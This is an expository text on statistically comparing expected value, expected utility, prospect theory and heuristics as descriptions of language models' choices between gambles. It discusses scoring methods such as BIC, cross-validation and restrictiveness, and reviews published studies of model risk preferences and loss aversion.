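With three fixed payoffs, a researcher can plot every gamble as a point in a triangle. EU predicts that lines joining equally good gambles are straight and parallel, whatever the utility function. Testing gambles from across the triangle therefore extends the common-ratio test to many more mixtures. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* used such a triangle for Gemma-2-9B.

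Choosing each new pair of gambles to estimate one theory's parameters efficiently can make predictions worse if that theory is wrong. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) simulated an algorithm that chooses pairs this way, with EU as the assumed theory. When the simulated choices followed EU, the algorithm learned faster than random selection did. When they followed CPT, the EU model fitted to the algorithm's pairs predicted choices across the full set of gambles worse than one fitted to randomly selected pairs. A comparison therefore needs a random sample of pairs as well as pairs on which the theories disagree.

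Researchers can check whether a set of gambles can tell the theories apart before asking a language model anything. They simulate choices from each theory with realistic noise, fit all five theories to each simulated dataset, and count how often the theory that generated the choices scores best. If CPT often scores best on choices that EU generated, the researchers need to change the gambles or the scoring method.

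## Scoring the theories by held-out prediction and penalized fit

Researchers who fit several theories to the same choices need a score to rank them. The common scores measure different things, so a theory can rank first on one and last on another.

### Four scores for a prediction

The log-likelihood measures how much probability a theory gave to the answers that the language model actually chose:

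$$\ln L = \sum_i \ln P(\text{answer}_i) .$$

The score is in nats when it uses natural logarithms. Guessing between two options gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores −0.69 nats per answer. A theory that gave every observed answer a probability of 1 would score 0.

Mean squared error compares choice rates instead of single answers. For each pair of gambles, the researcher squares the difference between the predicted and observed rates, then averages over the pairs. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the option the theory predicts is more likely to be chosen. Correlation measures how closely the predicted rates rise and fall with the observed ones.

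Suppose a language model chooses the first gamble in three pairs at rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Expected value with a logit choice rule predicts 0.85, 0.45 and 0.30. The priority heuristic, with an error rate of 0.01, predicts 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01.

| Score | EV with logit | Priority heuristic | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Log-likelihood per answer | −0.56 | −1.24 | −0.69 |
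| Mean squared error | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.87 | undefined |

The heuristic has the best accuracy because it picks the majority option in all three pairs, but it does worse than guessing on log-likelihood and squared error. EV is less accurate only because of the middle pair, where it predicts 0.45 instead of 0.6 and so picks the minority option.

Accuracy does not measure how confident a prediction is. The heuristic's accuracy is 0.73 at any error rate below 0.5, but its log-likelihood is highest, at −0.58 per answer, when the error rate is 0.27. The accuracies that Wang and colleagues reported have the same limitation.

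In a cooperation experiment analyzed in *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026), one theory allowed only three of eight possible strategies, and 55% of the 96 participants used one of those three. But when Cueva converted the theory into probabilities, using a method that penalized flexibility and treated all the strategies the theory excluded as equally likely, it described the data worse than a uniform guess. With a logit, the same theory described the data better than the uniform guess, because it could treat some excluded strategies as more likely than others.

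Log-likelihood and squared error both reward accurate probabilities. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) shows that the true average minimizes expected squared error and the true distribution maximizes expected log-likelihood. The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. If a language model chooses an option 5% of the time, predictions of 0.01 and 0.0001 have similar squared errors relative to that rate, 0.0016 and 0.0025. Their expected log-likelihoods, however, are 0.04 and 0.26 nats per answer below that of the true rate. When choices are nearly deterministic, a few stray answers can therefore determine which theory has the better log-likelihood.

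Correlation does not depend on the overall level of the predictions. A theory that predicted half of each observed rate (0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 in the example) would correlate perfectly with the observed rates but predict the wrong option in two of the three pairs.

### Charging for parameters

Since EV and EU are special cases of CPT, a fair comparison has to charge CPT for its extra parameters. The two most common penalized scores multiply the log-likelihood by −2 and add a charge for each parameter, so lower is better:

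$$AIC = 2k - 2\ln L, \qquad BIC = k \ln n - 2\ln L .$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $n$ the number of observations. AIC estimates how well the fitted theory would predict new data from the same source. BIC approximates how strongly the data support the theory, averaged over its possible parameter values. BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC when there are at least eight observations, so it selects simpler theories more often. Both scores assume that the observations are independent.

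### A thousand answers to ten questions

BIC depends on the number of observations, $n$, and with language models it is unclear what to count as an observation. People get tired of repeated questions, but a researcher can ask a language model the same question a hundred times at little cost.

Suppose a researcher presents ten pairs of gambles 100 times each. CPT has two more parameters than its rival and gains 0.02 nats per answer, so it gives the actual answers about 2% more probability on average. BIC doubles the log-likelihood, so with 1,000 answers the gain is 2 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 40 and the penalty for the extra parameters is 2 × ln 1,000 = 13.8, which gives CPT a much better score. If the researcher instead counts each pair as one observation, the gain is 2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.4 and the penalty is 2 × ln 10 = 4.6, so CPT scores worse than its rival.

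The right sample size, 1,000 answers or ten gamble pairs, depends on the question. If the answers are independent draws, they are good evidence that cumulative prospect theory (CPT) comes closer to the choice rates on these ten pairs. They are much weaker evidence that it would come closer on an eleventh pair, because a chance fit to one pair is counted 100 times, once for each answer.

The problem is worst when choices are near-deterministic. Suppose the model is asked about each of ten pairs 100 times and always gives the same answer to a given pair. CPT predicts all ten pairs correctly and EU predicts nine. With a constant error rate, CPT's best log-likelihood is 0 and EU's is about −325. That gap comes from a single pair, yet it would outweigh any standard penalty for extra parameters.

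A rough correction, borrowed from survey statistics, replaces the number of answers with an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} .$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per pair, and $\rho$ measures how similar the theories' relative performance is across answers to the same pair. At $\rho = 0$ every answer counts in full, and at $\rho = 1$ each pair counts as one answer. In the example with 0.02 nats, CPT needs about 280 effective answers to win, so it loses if $\rho$ exceeds roughly 0.026.

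Resampling by gamble avoids having to choose $n$. The researcher draws ten pairs at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each pair drawn, and recalculates the difference between the theories' scores. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the ranking depends on which pairs were in the set. The scores should come from held-out choices, because otherwise CPT would fit at least as well as EV and EU in every resample.

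Plonsky and colleagues resampled problems this way in a competition to predict human choices, because the test data contained 180,000 choices by 240 people but only 60 problems. The winning entry, which used machine learning, had a mean squared error of 0.0057, and the runner-up, a purely behavioral model, had 0.0059. The difference was not statistically significant, even with so many choices.

If a language model answers many questions in one conversation, its early answers may influence later ones, so the researcher should resample whole conversations, or both conversations and gambles. More repetitions don't make up for too few gambles. When Ge and colleagues raised repetitions from ten to fifty, they measured the same few choice rates more precisely but had no new pairs on which to test a theory.

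### What to hold out

In held-out prediction, the researcher fits each theory to some of the choices and scores it on the rest, instead of applying a penalty. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into several parts, called folds, and holds out each in turn. The result depends heavily on whether the held-out part contains new answers, new gambles or new kinds of gamble.

If the researcher holds out 20 of the 100 answers to each pair, the split leaks information, because the fitting data include the test questions and most of their answers. A lookup table that records the choice rate for each pair among the other 80 answers will predict the held-out answers about as well as any theory can, even though it contains no theory and can't predict the choice in a new pair. CPT can benefit from the leak in the same way, by bending its curves to match the ten known rates.

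Holding out whole pairs prevents this. Plonsky and colleagues fitted theories to 182 problems and tested them on 48 others from the same range. Researchers testing language models also have to keep close variants of a pair in the same fold, such as versions with the options swapped or the payoffs multiplied by ten. Under power utility, the same option is better in both versions, so splitting them across folds would reveal much of the answer.

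A harder test holds out a whole kind of gamble. The researcher could fit the theories to probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and test them on choices involving a probability of 0.01, or fit them to small stakes and test them on large ones. This shows whether the fitted curves hold outside the range of gambles used to fit them. Brandstätter and colleagues came close to such a test with human choices, and CPT predicted those choices less accurately than the priority heuristic when its parameters came from other researchers' problems. Some splits of this kind are impossible. For example, a fit to gains alone cannot predict choices between mixed gambles, because it leaves loss aversion unknown.

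### Completeness, and how the theories score on people

A held-out error is hard to interpret alone, because part of it is noise that no theory could predict. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg and colleagues place each theory on a scale between a naive rule and the best achievable prediction:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}} .$$

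Each $E$ is a prediction error on held-out data. The naive rule scores 0% and the best achievable prediction 100%.

They applied the measure to 8,906 certainty equivalents that 179 students in Zurich gave for 50 two-outcome lotteries. The naive rule was expected value, and the best achievable prediction was a lookup table with the average answer for each lottery.

| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
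|---|---|---|
| EV | 103.81 | 0% |
| EU | 99.67 | 11% |
| CPT | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

CPT's advantage came almost entirely from probability weighting. Its fitted exponents were 1.02 for gains and 0.98 for losses, so the value function was nearly a straight line.

The score for EU may be too low. As printed, the EU formula uses a lottery's expected utility as the predicted certainty equivalent without converting it back into money. With an exponent of 0.88, the formula would value a sure payment of 100 at about 58, so the fit has to keep the exponent close to 1 (it was 0.98). The CPT formula has the same flaw, but the fit can still adjust CPT's probability weights.

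Fudenberg and colleagues split the answers at random, so the same 50 lotteries appeared in both the fitting and the test data. This suits their purpose of measuring how much of the predictable variation each formula could capture, but it does not show how well cumulative prospect theory would predict valuations of new lotteries. They did not include the priority heuristic, which could not be tested directly on these data because it predicts choices between options without putting a price on them.

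Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, had a language model search for a better formula for the 25 lotteries with gains in these data. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the average valuations and could write and test any prediction program. In all ten folds it chose a utility curve with rank-based probability weights, the family of formulas that includes CPT for gains. The resulting predictions had a completeness of 0.989, close to that of CPT with only two parameters. The data are public, so the language model may have seen them in training.

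Plonsky and colleagues also converted each theory's error on choice rates in their 48 test problems into an equivalent number of observations. This is the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the theory does. They then fed each theory's predictions and a description of the problem into a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The forest can correct predictions that are too extreme.

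| Theory | Error alone | Equivalent number of people | Error within the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.2 | 0.0092 |
| CPT with logit | 0.0198 | 7.2 | 0.0190 |
| CPT without noise | 0.1406 | 0.97 | 0.0232 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.57 | 0.0375 |

On its own, the priority heuristic predicted the next person's choice less accurately than one other person's choice would have. Its error was 12 times that of CPT with a logit, but only twice as large within the forest. This is further evidence that the heuristic's all-or-nothing predictions caused most of the gap, although the forest also used the description of the problem and so could make up for some of the heuristic's other failings. Within the forest, CPT without noise did nearly as well as CPT with a logit.

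Plonsky and colleagues also had the heuristic choose the gamble with the higher expected value whenever that value was more than twice the other's. They did not include expected utility, so the results can't show how much cumulative prospect theory gained from probability weighting or loss aversion. Their fitted loss-aversion coefficient was only 1.14, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median of 2.25.

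These human scores are a useful benchmark for language models, but the raw errors aren't directly comparable because they depend partly on the number of answers per pair. With ten answers per pair, a theory that exactly predicts a true choice rate of 0.5 still has an expected squared error of 0.025, which is higher than CPT's 0.020 on people. With fifty answers, this minimum falls to 0.005. If $r$ is the observed rate among $m$ independent answers, the researcher can estimate the minimum for a pair as $r(1-r)/(m-1)$ and use the average over pairs as the best achievable error.

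Completeness can also mislead when the naive rule already predicts well. Suppose the naive rule is EV, with an error of 0.012 on a language model's choices, while CPT has an error of 0.011 and the floor is 0.010. CPT is then 50% complete, although it reduces the error by only 0.001. Using guessing as the naive rule, or reporting the errors themselves, would show how small the improvement is.

### Flexibility beyond the number of parameters

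CPT's 95% could mean that it describes people well, or that it would fit almost any set of valuations. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* introduced a measure called restrictiveness to tell these apart. The researcher generates random valuations that obey a few basic rules, such as rising with the prizes, and fits the theory to them. Restrictiveness is the theory's average error on them as a fraction of a naive rule's error. A value near 0 means the theory can fit almost anything.

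In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, a version of CPT with one exponent and two weighting parameters had a restrictiveness of 0.123, meaning it removed about 88% of EV's error on random valuations. Fixing one weighting parameter raised restrictiveness to 0.584 and barely changed completeness on the human data. The simpler version's good fit is therefore stronger evidence about people than the full version's, because the simpler version fits random valuations much less well.

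Counting parameters doesn't reveal such differences reliably. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites restrictiveness values from 0.28 to 0.92 for versions of CPT and a related theory, and the values differ widely between versions with the same number of parameters. By its measure, a theory with all its parameters fixed in advance is as restrictive as possible. For example, CPT with the human median parameters from 1992 can't be adjusted to fit a language model's choices, so predicting them accurately would count considerably in its favor.

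AIC and BIC penalize theories equally if they have the same number of parameters, even when one theory is more flexible. Cueva simulated certainty equivalents for 50 lotteries from two theories with two parameters each. Expected utility (EU) had an exponent and a wealth level, while dual theory had linear utility and two probability weighting parameters. When EU generated the data, AIC and BIC selected it in only 48% of simulations, and cross-validation selected it in 68%. When dual theory generated the data, all three methods selected it more than 99% of the time. Dual theory can mimic EU but not the reverse, because EU's parameters both control the curvature of utility, while dual theory's control the shape and height of the weighting curve.

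Cueva recommends minimum description length, which charges a theory for every dataset it could have fitted:

$$-\ln L + \ln \sum_{\text{possible datasets}} L_{\max} .$$

$L_{\max}$ is the best likelihood the theory could achieve on each dataset. With one answer to each of ten pairs, there are 1,024 possible datasets. A theory that could fit all of them perfectly has a penalty of ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats, which exactly cancels its advantage over guessing. A theory that could fit only 20 of them perfectly might have a penalty as small as 3.0 nats, and it scores better than guessing if the actual answers are among those 20. In the simulations with EU and dual theory, the correct theory scored better 99% of the time, whichever of the two had generated the data.

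The penalty for flexibility also depends on the gambles. In another set of simulations, Cueva compared a one-parameter EU with a one-parameter weighting model. When the payoffs covered only a narrow range, EU's exponent hardly affected its predictions, so small errors in the data produced large errors in the estimated exponent. As a result, cross-validation selected EU for only 56% of the datasets that EU had generated. When the probabilities covered a narrow range, it selected the weighting model for only 49% of the datasets that model had generated. A researcher can calculate the penalty for each theory before collecting any answers, and a large difference is a sign that the usual scores will favor the more flexible theory.

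The choice of score also matters for real people. Cueva fitted ten models to each of the 179 students in the Zurich data and counted how many students were assigned to each model under each score. The table shows the five main models.

| Score | EV | EU | Weighting only, one parameter | Weighting only, two parameters | Full prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1 | 5 | 29 | 53 | 76 |
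| BIC | 4 | 9 | 49 | 70 | 44 |
| Cross-validation | 4 | 7 | 26 | 43 | 78 |
| Description length | 9 | 11 | 86 | 56 | 15 |

The scores select models with different numbers of parameters for a typical student, but every score selects a model with probability weighting for at least 158 of the 179 students. That agreement is stronger evidence that people distort probabilities than any single score could provide. The evidence for a curved value function is weaker, because description length selects models without one for most students.

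## Where prospect theory fits best, and why

Some language models give the answers that led Kahneman and Tversky to propose prospect theory. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin put six questions about preferences to twelve language models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Three of the questions test parts of prospect theory. The one on diminishing sensitivity has two scenarios. In the first, the model has received 1,000 dollars and chooses between a sure gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000. In the second, it has received 2,000 dollars and chooses between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. The final amounts are the same, but most people take the sure gain in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

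For each of four model families, the table gives the share of human-like answers from the large, advanced model that Bini and colleagues used as the benchmark.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other three questions concern narrow framing, ambiguity and patience. Across all six, newer models gave human-like answers significantly more often than older ones. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers on one question, while Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Larger models also gave human-like answers more often than smaller ones of the same generation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

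Diminishing sensitivity has the strongest support here, and it rules out expected utility applied to total wealth. It does not require the rest of prospect theory, because a power utility function that starts from zero and is mirrored for losses predicts the same two answers without loss aversion or distorted probabilities.

Some of the human-like answers may also come from text about prospect theory. Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three prospect-theory questions, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%.

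### Framing in new scenarios

For *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote scenarios that no model could have seen in training. Each offers three options with the same expected value: half a point for sure, one point with probability 0.5, or two points with probability 0.25. One version of each scenario describes an opportunity to gain and the other a threat of loss. Payne gave both versions to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning, 25 times each. Prospect theory predicts that the models will choose the safe option more often in the gain version.

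| Scenario | Safe choices, gain version | Safe choices, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Four scenarios went the predicted way and two hardly differed between versions. The career scenario went strongly the other way, in all five models.

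The effect is largest in the championship game, but a coach who cares only about winning might make the same choices. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left, so the safe option guarantees a lead, while the riskiest gives only a 25% chance of one. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and half a point would not help. GPT-4o gave this reason for choosing the all-out attack, which it called the only realistic chance of changing the game.

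In the border and maritime scenarios, the models that took more risk under threat nearly always chose the middle option. CPT with the median human parameters predicts little interest in that option. In the gain version it values the three options at 0.543, 0.421 and 0.535, so the middle one comes last. Power utility never ranks it first either, because an exponent below 1 favors the sure half point and an exponent above 1 favors the long shot. The shift toward risk under threat agrees with prospect theory, but the choice of the middle option suggests that the diplomacy and military force in the story also affected the models' choices.

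Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. The models called the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. The worked answers from o3 use a linear value function, which makes indifference the only correct answer, so this result is weak evidence of what the models prefer when no value function is given.

Both papers report patterns of choice, but neither fits prospect theory and competing models to the same answers. They therefore can't show whether prospect theory predicts the choice rates better than a simpler formula.

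### Nine language models and five formulas

Marks and Vollberg ran that comparison in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, where prospect theory came first for eight of nine language models. They gave each model 90 choices, each in its own prompt, and repeated this for 30 simulated participants, which are runs with their own randomly drawn gambles. Each language model therefore made about 2,700 choices.

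Every gamble had two equally likely outcomes, with amounts between £0.20 and £12. A third of the choices were between a guaranteed zero and a gamble with a possible gain and a possible loss. Another third offered a possible gain or a smaller sure gain, and the rest offered a possible loss or a smaller sure loss. For half of the choices with a sure gain or loss, Marks and Vollberg drew the sure amount from values within 20% of the gamble's expected value.

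Four of their five formulas build on one another, and all four use a logit choice rule. Expected value has only a sensitivity parameter. Expected utility adds an exponent, three-parameter prospect theory adds loss aversion, and four-parameter prospect theory gives losses their own exponent. None of these four includes probability weighting, and 50:50 gambles could not have revealed its shape. The fifth is the feelings formula.

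Marks and Vollberg ranked the formulas by BIC, where lower is better. The table gives the BIC of the four formulas on the ladder, with the best in bold. The last column is the loss aversion they estimated from the mixed gambles alone.

| Language model | EV | Expected utility | Prospect theory, 3 parameters | Prospect theory, 4 parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 2,520.9 | 2,158.1 | 2,147.1 | **2,041.0** | 1.19 |
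| gemini-3-flash | 1,560.2 | 1,249.5 | 1,134.1 | **1,095.4** | 1.04 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 3,526.5 | 3,370.0 | 2,708.6 | **2,680.5** | 0.88 |
| gpt-5-nano | 879.4 | 886.4 | 871.5 | **736.2** | 1.03 |
| gpt-5.2 | 1,381.6 | 1,118.9 | 1,044.1 | **1,028.2** | 1.08 |
| grok-4.3 | 1,890.4 | 1,335.4 | **1,273.3** | 1,280.4 | 1.08 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 2,054.7 | 1,351.8 | **1,291.6** | 1,298.4 | 1.05 |
| llama-3.1-70b | 3,233.5 | 3,027.6 | 3,012.8 | **2,832.2** | 1.03 |
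| llama-4-maverick | 3,750.6 | 3,554.8 | 3,560.4 | **3,424.2** | 1.59 |

For llama-4-maverick, the feelings formula fit better still, at 2,707.5. Marks and Vollberg don't take this as evidence that feelings guided its choices, since the model had no access to its earlier ratings when it chose. All four formulas on the ladder fit this model's choices worse than a constant choice rate does.

For llama-3.1-70b, expected utility predicts 74.0% of choices correctly and three-parameter prospect theory 73.0%, but prospect theory has the lower (better) BIC.

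### What each parameter contributes

In six of the eight language models where prospect theory outperformed the alternatives, the largest drop in BIC comes at the first step, when expected utility replaces expected value. For kimi-k2.5, that step lowers BIC by 703 points, while adding loss aversion lowers it by only 60.

How much credit prospect theory deserves for this depends on how expected utility is defined. This study's version mirrors the utility curve for losses, whereas traditional expected utility applies to total wealth and has no reference point. A defender of prospect theory can fairly claim the mirrored curve's success, even though the table lists it as expected utility.

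The exponent also changes how the predicted noise grows with the stakes. In a mixed gamble against a guaranteed zero, this is its only effect, because the gamble is worth taking whenever the gain exceeds the loss, and changing the exponent can't reverse that choice. EV with a logit predicts many more errors over pennies than over pounds, so if a language model chooses just as reliably at both scales, the fitted exponent will fall below 1 for that reason alone. Since the published scores pool all three kinds of gamble, they don't show how much of the improvement comes from attitudes to risk and how much from noise.

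Loss aversion improves the fit substantially for some models but is weak where Marks and Vollberg measured it directly. The estimates run from 0.88 to 1.19, except for 1.59 for llama-4-maverick, which no formula on the ladder describes well. The usual human figures are 2.25, from the 1992 experiment, and 1.96, from a recent meta-analysis. Tak and colleagues also found a loss aversion of about 1 on mixed 50:50 gambles in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, another family of language models.

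Even these small λ estimates need careful interpretation, because the fits allow different exponents for gains and losses. The ratio of a loss's value to that of an equal gain, ignoring sign, therefore changes with the amount, and λ gives it only at £1. For claude-sonnet-4.5, the fitted ratio is 1.30 at £0.20 and 1.04 at £12. For llama-4-maverick, it falls from 1.97 to 1.13 over the same range.

### The 184 gambles with nothing to gain on average

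Prospect theory's most lopsided win comes from the second study by Marks and Vollberg, which presented the gambles as stock trades. The language model decides whether to buy a stock when tomorrow's news is equally likely to raise its price by one percentage or lower it by another. For gpt-5-nano, 30 simulated participants made 45 decisions each, 1,350 in total. When each decision had a separate prompt, the BIC was 262.7 for expected value and 43.6 for three-parameter prospect theory.

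The 219-point gap is weaker evidence against EV than its size suggests. gpt-5-nano bought every gamble whose possible gain was larger than its possible loss and none whose gain was smaller, exactly as EV predicts. In the remaining 184 gambles, the two amounts were equal, and it always declined.

EV with a logit predicts a choice rate of one half in those 184 cases, as it does for any pair with equal expected values. Each answer therefore costs ln 2 nats, the same as guessing, and the total cost is

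$$184 \times \ln 2 = 127.5 .$$

EV's whole misfit, the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, is 127.7. The other 1,166 choices together contribute about 0.2.

Loss aversion even slightly above 1 removes the misfit, because it gives a gamble with equal gain and loss a negative value. The exponent in expected utility doesn't help, since it transforms both amounts identically. Keeping EV and adding a separate choice rate for ties, which would be estimated at zero, would also remove the misfit. The last row of the table shows the effect of that change.

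| Formula | Parameters | Misfit | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV | 1 | 127.7 | 262.7 |
| Expected utility | 2 | 127.7 | 269.8 |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 11.0 | 43.6 |
| Prospect theory, separate exponents | 4 | 7.2 | 43.2 |
| EV with a rate for ties | 2 | about 0.2 | about 15 |

Prospect theory could not have matched that last score of 15, because BIC adds a penalty of 21.6 for its three parameters even when the fit is perfect. The comparison is too favorable to the tie rule, which someone could only have thought of after seeing the answers, and the rule would have to predict new choices before it could be called the better theory. But the comparison shows that the 219 points measure how badly EV handles ties and are not evidence against EV anywhere else.

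Accuracy has the same problem. Marks and Vollberg count a predicted rate of exactly one half as a prediction to gamble, so EV gets all 184 ties wrong and scores 86.4%. If they had counted ties as predictions to decline, EV would have scored 100%.

Ties matter in the first study too, where they make up about a fifth of the choices. For gpt-5-nano, 571 ties account for 395.8 of EV's misfit of 435.8. The model took the gamble in 14% of these ties. If EV had a second parameter that set the rate of taking the gamble in ties at 14%, its BIC would be about 558, well below the 736.2 of the best version of prospect theory.

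The same repair fails for the other seven language models that prospect theory fitted best. EV's fit is still more than 200 BIC points worse in every case. For kimi-k2.5, the repair lowers EV's BIC only from 2,055 to about 2,030, compared with 1,292 for prospect theory. These language models depart from EV on gambles that are not ties. Prospect theory has a real advantage over EV here, though part of it may still come from how the exponent changes the noise.

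### Whether declining a tie is loss aversion

A language model that turns down 184 out of 184 bets with an equal chance of winning and losing the same amount is loss averse by one traditional standard. Kahneman and Tversky based loss aversion partly on the observation that most people dislike such bets.

Prospect theory also gives loss aversion a size, λ, but these choices put a tight limit on it. Among the amounts Marks and Vollberg used, the smallest ratio of a gain to a smaller loss is 1.11 (10 against 9). With a linear value function, every λ between 1 and 1.11 therefore predicts the same 1,350 decisions. The fitted value of 1.106 reflects the spacing of the amounts, and a finer grid would probably have given a lower number. Marks and Vollberg mark this estimate as one not to interpret, as they do for λ wherever a formula predicts at least 98% of the choices.

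A simple estimation method can make a model look loss averse just because it declines ties. In their coin flips with a gain of $6, Yechiam and Tarabeih raised the loss in steps of a dollar. To estimate loss aversion, λ, they divided 6 by the smallest loss the model rejected and by the largest it accepted, then averaged the two ratios. An EV maximizer has no particular dislike of losses, but if it declines ties, it accepts a loss of $5 and rejects one of $6, which gives a λ of 1.10. If it accepted ties, its λ would be 0.93.

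Ordinary risk aversion could also explain the stock trades. Suppose an investor puts everything into the stock and has logarithmic utility, a standard form of expected utility over total wealth. A gamble between a 10% rise and a 10% fall lowers this investor's expected utility, since 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. A gamble between a 10% rise and a 9% fall is just worth taking, since 1.10 × 0.91 = 1.001. The same calculation gives the observed answer for every pair of amounts on the grid, without any loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg did not fit a utility function of this kind, so the poor score of their mirrored version is not evidence against this explanation.

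Payne provides some evidence for a simple tie-breaking rule. After GPT-4o and o3 said the three mathematical options were equally good, he repeated the problem and required them to pick one. In all 399 usable answers, the models chose the sure option, in both the gain and loss versions. In one, o3 called taking the risk-free option "a natural tie-breaker". Prospect theory's mirrored curve would have predicted more gambling in the loss version. But these models are different from gpt-5-nano, and every option in both versions improved on the starting position, so prospect theory could treat them all as gains.

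Two more stock trades would separate the explanations. In the first, the stock could rise 10.1% or fall 10%. A tie rule predicts buying, since the expected value is positive, but an agent with a loss aversion of 1.05 and the logarithmic investor would both decline. In the second, the stock could rise 0.51% or fall 0.50%. The logarithmic investor would buy, because risk matters less at small stakes, but the loss-averse agent would still decline.

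The term "loss aversion" seems best reserved for a model that turns down bets in its favor, and gpt-5-nano better described as declining fair bets. The size of loss aversion is disputed even in people. According to Yechiam and Tarabeih, a reanalysis of the data behind the human average of 1.96 found only 1.07, not significantly different from neutral, when gains and losses were equal in size and the lotteries came in no set order.

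### A bias that ignores the amounts

A second comparison also favored a form of prospect theory, with an addition. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. (This is a different group from the Wang, Li and Chen who fitted utility functions to open models.) Each model completed 30 sessions, and the study used data from 747 people as a benchmark.

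The formula that fitted best adds a bias toward or away from gambling that has nothing to do with the values. When the bias $\beta$ is positive, the predicted rate is

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \beta + \frac{1-\beta}{1 + e^{-\theta\,(V_{\text{gamble}} - V_{\text{sure}})}} .$$

At $\beta = 0.2$, the predicted rate is 0.6 instead of 0.5 for a gamble as good as the sure amount, and 0.2 even for a terrible gamble. A negative bias lowers the rates in a similar way. Wang, Liu and colleagues estimated one bias for gambles with only gains and another for gambles with only losses.

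With this bias in the formula, loss aversion fell from one generation to the next and dropped below 1 in GPT-4.1. A value of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. That model gambled about as often as people did and chose more consistently. The result supports prospect theory's general form, but not its best-known claim, that losses weigh more than equal gains. The models also saw the outcome of each gamble before making the next choice and were told to maximize their points, so the setting differs from a plain set of choices.

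### All the gambles in one prompt

In one condition of the gambling study by Marks and Vollberg, EV beat both versions of prospect theory. In this condition, gpt-5-nano received 45 gambles in a numbered list and answered them all at once, instead of getting a separate prompt for each choice. EV had the lowest BIC at 523.8, followed by expected utility at 528.7 and prospect theory at 532.5 with three parameters and 538.8 with four.

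gpt-5-nano took the gamble in 44% of ties, up from 14% with separate prompts, so EV's prediction of one half was now nearly right. Three extra parameters reduced the misfit by only 3.3 nats. That improvement lowers BIC by 6.6 points, but the penalty for the parameters raises it by 21.6.

EV wins narrowly, and AIC, which penalizes each parameter less, would instead put three-parameter prospect theory ahead by 1.8 points. EV also wins for only one language model. When kimi-k2.5 was given the same kind of list, prospect theory still fit its choices far better than EV did, scoring 1,018.7 against 1,330.2, and the model's loss aversion rose to 1.28, the highest that Marks and Vollberg found for it in any condition.

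In a third condition, each prompt included the participant's earlier ratings and choices. When one set of parameters had to fit all 30 simulated participants, the feelings formula fitted kimi-k2.5's choices better than prospect theory did, with a BIC of 984.8 against 1,393.3 (lower is better). Prospect theory with separate parameters for each participant fitted better than both, with a BIC of 819.4, even after the penalty for its 90 parameters. With their own history in the prompt, runs that had started from the same instructions drifted toward different attitudes to risk, which separate parameters can capture.

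## Where expected value with noise is enough

Marks and Vollberg found that expected value (EV) beat prospect theory for one language model in one condition. The data of Ge and colleagues support EV much more strongly. They tested 20 language models: seven commercial ones, seven open ones, and six intermediate versions saved during the training of Olmo 3, an open family.

Ge and colleagues asked each language model 54 questions, each in both orders and with three different instructions about explaining the answer, for a total of 324. In six of the 54, the three pairs of gambles appeared with stated probabilities, once as gains and once as losses. The other 48 replaced the probabilities with payoff histories, which are lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from the same gambles.

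### Two groups of language models

Ge and colleagues compared the choice rates with those of an agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value (EV). The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro), below 0.5 for the conversational models, and only 0.14 for the 360 people. Ge and colleagues attribute the low human figure to the gambles they selected, which resemble problems that became famous because people depart from EV on them.

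The conversational models were not close to people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. Commercial models in the same group correlated with one another above 0.8, while correlations between the groups were typically 0.6 or lower.

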